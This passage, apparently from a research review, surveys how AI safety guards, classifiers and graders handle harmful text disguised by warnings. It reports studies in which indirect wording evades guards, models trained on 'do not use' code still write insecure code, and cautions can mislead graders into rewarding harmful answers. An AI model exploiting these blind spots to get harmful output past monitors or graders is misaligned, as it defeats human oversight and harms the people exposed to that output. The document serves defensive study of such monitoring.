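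A guard in front of a chatbot often has even less evidence. When someone asks for a draft of a fraud alert, no link or recipient exists yet. The request could come from a bank's communications department or from a scammer, and either could use the finished text. The guard can check the conversation for other signs, such as a request for a payment to a private account, but sometimes the only protection comes later, from whoever delivers the message or processes the payment.

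### How written policies define harm

Annotators and classifiers can label function only if their policy addresses it. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 harm categories from 17 published policies, classifiers and benchmarks to see whether any covered children who tell a chatbot about abuse. They sorted each definition by what it describes.

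| What the definition describes | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The content or output | 104 | Llama Guard: responses that enable, encourage or endorse non-violent crimes |
| The user's intent | 25 | Anthropic's usage policy: using the system to compromise computer networks |
| The user's own condition | 15 | OpenAI's moderation tool: a speaker who intends to harm themselves |
| Unclear | 30 | WildGuard: names of categories without definitions |

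Most policies thus define harm by output, but not necessarily by function, because Egal and Taskin count both form and function as output. Perspective's profanity category covers swear words, which are a matter of form. Llama Guard's category for non-violent crimes covers responses that enable or encourage such crimes, which is a matter of function.

The definitions differ in how well they fit an inverted warning. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a polite false alert that claims to come from a bank fits none of them. OpenAI's moderation tool has a category for advice on how to commit illicit acts, but a false alert is part of a fraud rather than advice on how to commit one. Llama Guard's wording fits better because a chatbot that writes the alert enables a crime.

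Some policies address the problem directly. The policy in *SafeLens* (2026), a video guard, requires the system to flag impersonation, false claims made to deceive people, and unauthorised promotion of gambling, alcohol or tobacco. That would cover many false-alarm scams and some promotional cautions, but again, the content may not show whether a promotion is authorised.

A clear policy only works if the model follows it. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models separate written criteria for appearance, intent and usable help. All four flagged too many texts for their appearance, including some that were mild, joking or quoted. They also confused intent with usable help. When a text called for different verdicts on those two criteria, GPT-5.2 got both right in only 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7% to 47%. The reference answers came from another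 model's scores and a set of fixed rules, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers.

One of their examples has the form of a warning. A user asks which piracy websites to avoid most, and Llama 3.1 flags the question as giving usable help with piracy. The flag is wrong by the written criterion, because the question contains no such help. The reply might, however, since a user could visit the sites it lists. A guard can't determine from the question alone whether the user wants to avoid the sites or visit them, but it can at least check whether the reply names them.

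## Training experiments on warnings, wording and harm

A developer who wants a model to handle inverted warnings might collect bad examples and mark them as bad. A language model trained on these examples learns to write text like them, while a classifier learns only to label them.

### Insecure code labelled "do not use"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a warning stops a language model from learning what it warns against. Enkhbayar fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, on different sets of programming text, each mixed with clean code. One set presented insecure code as correct, and another wrapped insecure code in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". A third described security flaws in prose, and a fourth only mentioned them, for instance in fiction about hackers. A control set contained only secure code.

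Enkhbayar then asked the resulting models for ordinary functions, such as database queries.

| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about security flaws | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions of flaws | 23.3% | 0% |
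| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The model trained on warnings wrote insecure code almost as often as the model trained without them. It also put a warning on every output, including the 23% that had none of the insecure patterns. This fits Enkhbayar's explanation that the model learned which text tends to follow which, rather than what the warning meant. Most of its outputs were harmful content with a warning attached, which is one kind of inverted warning.

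The rates for insecure code are all consistent with 30 outputs per condition. If the samples were that small, the warnings' true effect could range from a 27-point reduction in insecure code to a 14-point increase. Chance could also explain the smaller differences, such as the one between training on prose about flaws and no training, but not the rise from 16.7% to 76.7%.

To find the cause, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into "features" that tend to respond to particular kinds of content. One feature, associated with code execution, reached a strength of 150 to 180 for insecure code, with or without a warning, but stayed below 20 for secure code. A simple detector trained only on insecure code without warnings also detected insecure code with warnings. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents describing a flaw in the same way as committing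 one.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both kinds of text contained insecure code, so some features should activate on both even in a model that understood the warning. Comparing insecure code with prose that describes the flaw would be a better test. The analysis also used Gemma-2-2B, a different model from the one in the training experiment.

Telling the model to write secure code did not help, but telling it that its training might be compromised reduced insecure code to zero. Enkhbayar considers this impractical because the developer would already have to know about the problem. Switching off four features while the model was writing left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Further training with such features switched off brought the rate to zero.

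This is one author's work on small models and only on code, so results may differ for larger models or other kinds of text. The position of the label may matter too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaving it out when people use the model. A second paper with the same main title and year found that models trained this way on insecure code very rarely misbehaved by default. Prompts similar to the training instruction easily brought the bad behaviour back, so the models had still learned it.

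In Enkhbayar's experiment, the model learned to write the warning as part of its answer, so an ordinary request could produce both the warning and the insecure code. The studies measured different kinds of misbehaviour, but together they suggest that a label in the request can limit when a model repeats bad content, while the model may just learn to write the label too if it appears in the answer.

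### The same request at three levels of bluntness

A guard model only gives verdicts, so it can learn from harmful texts without learning to write them, but it can still learn the wrong reasons for its verdicts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that guards miss many harmful requests that are worded indirectly, and then describes retraining Qwen3Guard to see whether better data would help.

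The researcher used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and kept 197 for testing, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. Some training sets used the requests in their original wording, and others used a series of indirect, direct and blunt versions. The researcher repeated each kind of training three times and set the guard's threshold to give the same 1% false-flag rate as before.

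The table shows the averages. "Indirect harm caught" covers the 105 indirect test requests that the language model Gemma answers. "Danger words flagged" covers the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Training data | Indirect harm caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Danger words flagged | Harm caught on 24 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 1% | 0% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0% | 14% | 46% |
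| Harmful requests, original wording, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| Harmful series | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless series | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| Harmful and harmless series, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless series, plus danger-word series and score penalty | 88% | 1% | 5% | 52% |

After training on the harmful series, the guard caught nearly all the harmful indirect requests. But the harmless training requests were ordinary prompts that the researcher had not reworded, so indirect wording became a sign of harm. The guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests when they were worded indirectly, but fewer than 1% of the same requests in their original wording.

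The researcher fixed this by rewriting 450 harmless requests at the same three levels. False flags on indirect wording fell to 1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests. As in the earlier worked example, a feature that is equally common in harmful and harmless examples doesn't change the odds of harm, so the guard has to use something else, such as what the request asks for.

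Developers often try to reduce false flags with "hard negatives", which are harmless texts that look harmful. The researcher added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a test of needless refusal. When trained on these and the harmful requests in their original wording, the guard caught only 4% of the indirect harmful requests and, in the outside tests, none of the harmful requests that used persuasive arguments.

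The researcher's explanation is that the guard learned to discount indirect wording because OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and are all labelled safe. Adding the hard negatives to the two-sided series did not reduce detection of the study's own indirect requests, because that training set also had harmful examples in the same style. But adding them erased the improvement on outside tests and reduced false flags on danger words by only about one percentage point.

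Retraining on harmful requests caused the guard to flag harmless questions that contain danger words. Before retraining, it had flagged only 0.4% of the XSTest questions. The same problem would affect honest warnings. The researcher therefore wrote another series from 450 harmless requests with danger words, and added a penalty for changing the guard's original scores on harmless text. This roughly halved the false flags, to 5%, but also reduced the share of persuasive harmful requests the guard caught from 36% to 23%.

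Harmless examples containing danger words could not replace ordinary harmless ones. When they were the only harmless texts in training, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts very high harm scores. Compensating for this required a threshold so high that the guard caught only 40% of the indirect harmful requests.

The main results also held for Llama Guard 3. Training on the harmful series raised its detection of indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard then also flagged 38% of harmless indirect requests. Adding the harmless series reduced those false flags to 1% and left detection at about 90%. Danger words remained a bigger problem for this guard. Its false-flag rate was 30%, which fell to 13% with the extra series and penalty.

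The highest detection rates come from test requests that the researcher reworded the same way as the training requests. On the 24 outside tests, Qwen3Guard still missed 45% of harmful texts after training on both series. The requests were all in English and had no earlier conversation. The experiment varied bluntness rather than the presence of a warning.

### Pairs with a changed meaning

The bluntness series changes a text's wording but keeps its label. Counterfactual data instead changes a detail that reverses the correct label, while keeping the topic and much of the vocabulary. Training on these examples makes it harder for a classifier to rely on words that merely accompany harm.

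*HaloGuard 1.0* used such pairs on a large scale. For each narrow kind of harm, its developers listed harmless uses of the same vocabulary. For example, "accelerant" is associated with arson but also appears in questions about fire investigation. A language model then wrote a harmful request and a harmless twin together, in a similar style. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the collection, 35% were harmful, 48% were harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% were ordinary harmless requests.

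Across seven tests, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9 out of 100, and the larger model's was 92.0. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. These scores measure the whole guard, including its large training set and detailed policy, so they do not show how much the pairs contributed.

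*SafetyPairs* (2025) made a more direct comparison using images. Small classifiers trained with edited pairs did better on new images than those trained with conventional unpaired examples. The benefit appeared when training data was scarce, as it probably would be for inverted warnings.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies the idea to LLM judges and reports an improvement. In its worked example, one answer to a request gives illegal instructions, and the other refuses and offers advice on protecting belongings. A judge could tell these apart by the refusal alone, which is the shortcut Feng and colleagues found in guards. To prevent this, the training set would also need harmful answers that open with a refusal and safe answers without one.

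Liu and colleagues used counterfactual prompts to train a language model to respond more consistently. They applied this part of the training only to answers that GPT-4o had judged safe, to avoid reinforcing harmful ones. But if GPT-4o were too lenient towards harmful answers with cautious wording, the training could reinforce them.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A guard that works from a written policy could receive instructions to ignore disclaimers and judge what a text enables readers to do. This helps only if the guard's verdict depends on the policy.

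In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter guard on labels that contradicted each other by design. The same post could violate a strict policy and comply with a permissive one, so the guard could not succeed by memorising what bad posts look like. It scored an F1 of 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment. The policies deliberately left out questions about whether a claim was true or what its author intended. This made the labels more consistent, but the results are therefore little evidence of how the guard would handle warnings of invented dangers.

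In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether models change their verdicts when the policy changes. They removed only the rules that an unsafe text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a guard model specialised in reading policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

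Li and colleagues built a guard, LPG, that replaces written reasoning with a few internal steps. It reached 84.5% accuracy on their tests and ran about 11 times as fast as a model of similar size that reasoned in words. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) then replaced the rule that a text had broken with one that permitted the same conduct. LPG's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases, although it correctly identified the relevant rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time.

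Sadhu and colleagues also built a test from sets of two rules and two situations. For example, keeping a file for 400 days breaks a rule that sets a maximum of 90 days but satisfies one that sets a minimum of 90 days. Keeping it for 30 days does the reverse. As in the four-cell test of form and function, a classifier needs to consider both the rule and the situation to get all four combinations right.

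Random guessing would get all four verdicts right in 6.25% of sets. LPG did so in 1%, and a general-purpose model that had to answer immediately did so in none. A guard that ignores the rule does worse than guessing because it gives the same verdict under both rules, and one of those verdicts must be wrong. When the general-purpose model reasoned step by step, it got all four verdicts right in 74% of a 40-set sample (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%). The sample was small and covered only one model and prompt, but the result shows that the test is solvable.

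Reasoning helps much less on some other tests. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard on policies it had not seen in training. Reasoning raised its F1 from 86.6 to 88.2 and its average time per text from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. A version that reasoned only about cases it classed as difficult also scored 88.2, in 7.5 seconds. More reasoning lowered the score of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, from 86.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 77.7 at its highest.

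One possible reason for the small gain is that a guard can pass many policy tests without using the policy. Sadhu and colleagues found that a word-counting classifier that never saw the policy could solve four of seven public compliance tests. Random posts are also a weak test, because most are harmless under any reasonable policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that 95% to 96% of two models' verdicts on such posts stayed the same however detailed the policy was.

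### Judging the usable content of an answer

A grader's instructions can also rule out credit for cautious wording. The five-point scale in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how far an answer fulfils a harmful request, from 1 for a warning without harmful content to 5 for complete, usable help.

The middle of the scale is less clear because a score of 3 is for "partial or hedged fulfillment". A grader might give a 3 to complete instructions because they include doubts or cautions. It would be safer to score completeness alone and record hedging separately. Even clear criteria may not be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that models confused usable help with harmful intent even when given separate definitions.

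When OpenAI switched to judging answers for GPT-5, it also changed its policy on illegal activity. The old test was whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues describe a new threshold, "meaningful facilitation", based on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. This threshold can allow general information but rule out detailed instructions or troubleshooting. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to harm.

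During training, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. The invented scores below show how a caution can affect the reward.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with useful safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Harmful instructions with a caution, graded correctly | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The same answer, if the caution misleads the grader | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

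With a correct safety score, no amount of helpfulness can rescue the harmful answer. With a misled grader, it earns more than the refusal.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two models that otherwise had the same design and training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

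GPT-5's failures were also less severe than those of o3, an earlier model with refusal training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were graded as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. A language model graded the severity, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether adding a caution to an answer would change its grade.

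*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. It scored helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave no credit for unsafe answers. The overall average was 0.42, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56. Malicious requests leave little room for safe help, so a perfect score is unrealistic. The worse-scoring of the benign and ambiguous versions averaged only 0.44, which is therefore better evidence that the models had room to improve.

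Answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe even when they gave only general information. An answer that sounded general and cautious could still reveal how something worked or where its weak points were. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that were unsafe much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, so these results also depend on how well that one model recognises harm.

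Models seem to give safe partial help less often when requests include images. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family gave such answers more often than the other models tested, but its average rate was only 7.9%.

### Applying these methods to inverted warnings

None of these experiments trained a guard on inverted warnings, so the following is a proposal. A developer could choose 450 topics and write harmful and harmless advice on each, in three forms: with no caution, with a one-sentence caution, and as a full warning with a signal word, hazard, consequence and instruction. That would make 2,700 texts, as many as the two-sided bluntness experiment used for training.

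Each form would then be equally common among harmful and harmless texts. The harmless texts should include honest warnings with many danger words, and the harmful ones should include calm advice with none. The training set would also need ordinary texts from real use, since the guard whose harmless training examples all contained danger words had trouble with ordinary prompts.

For promotional warnings, the developer could pair the same text with different policies. The marmalade advertisement would comply with a policy that permits ordinary advertising but violate one that bans advertisements disguised as warnings, so a guard that gives the same verdict under both is not using the policy.

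A similar method could test whether a guard checks the facts. Advice to water a plant every day would be harmful if a fact sheet described the plant as a cactus, but harmless if it described a plant that needs daily watering. The results from Sadhu and colleagues suggest that a guard that answers immediately might ignore the fact sheet. The developer could therefore make the guard reason before it answers on texts that look like warnings, and answer immediately on the rest. The warning format would then affect how much checking a text gets, but wouldn't be treated as evidence that the text is harmful or safe.

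To check a grader, the developer could have it score an answer with and without the caution. If the caution leaves the usable harmful content unchanged, the harm score should not change. During training, the developer could use the lower of the two safety scores, so that the caution could not increase the reward. People would first need to check whether the caution changes the advice, because a caution such as "Never take more than two" may be what makes an answer safe.

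Developers should be more careful when training models that write text, because Enkhbayar's results suggest that adding "do not write this" to an inverted warning could teach the model to produce both the warning and the note. It would be safer to have a classifier judge such texts, or to train the language model on a good response to them.

The final test should include a kind of inverted warning that the guard did not see in training. For instance, if the training texts gave bad household and health advice, the test could use false security alerts, with genuine alerts for comparison. If the guard improved only on new household and health advice, it might have learned the style or subject matter of the training texts. If it also caught more false security alerts, without flagging more genuine ones, that would be better evidence that it had learned to judge what a warning leads people to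 do.
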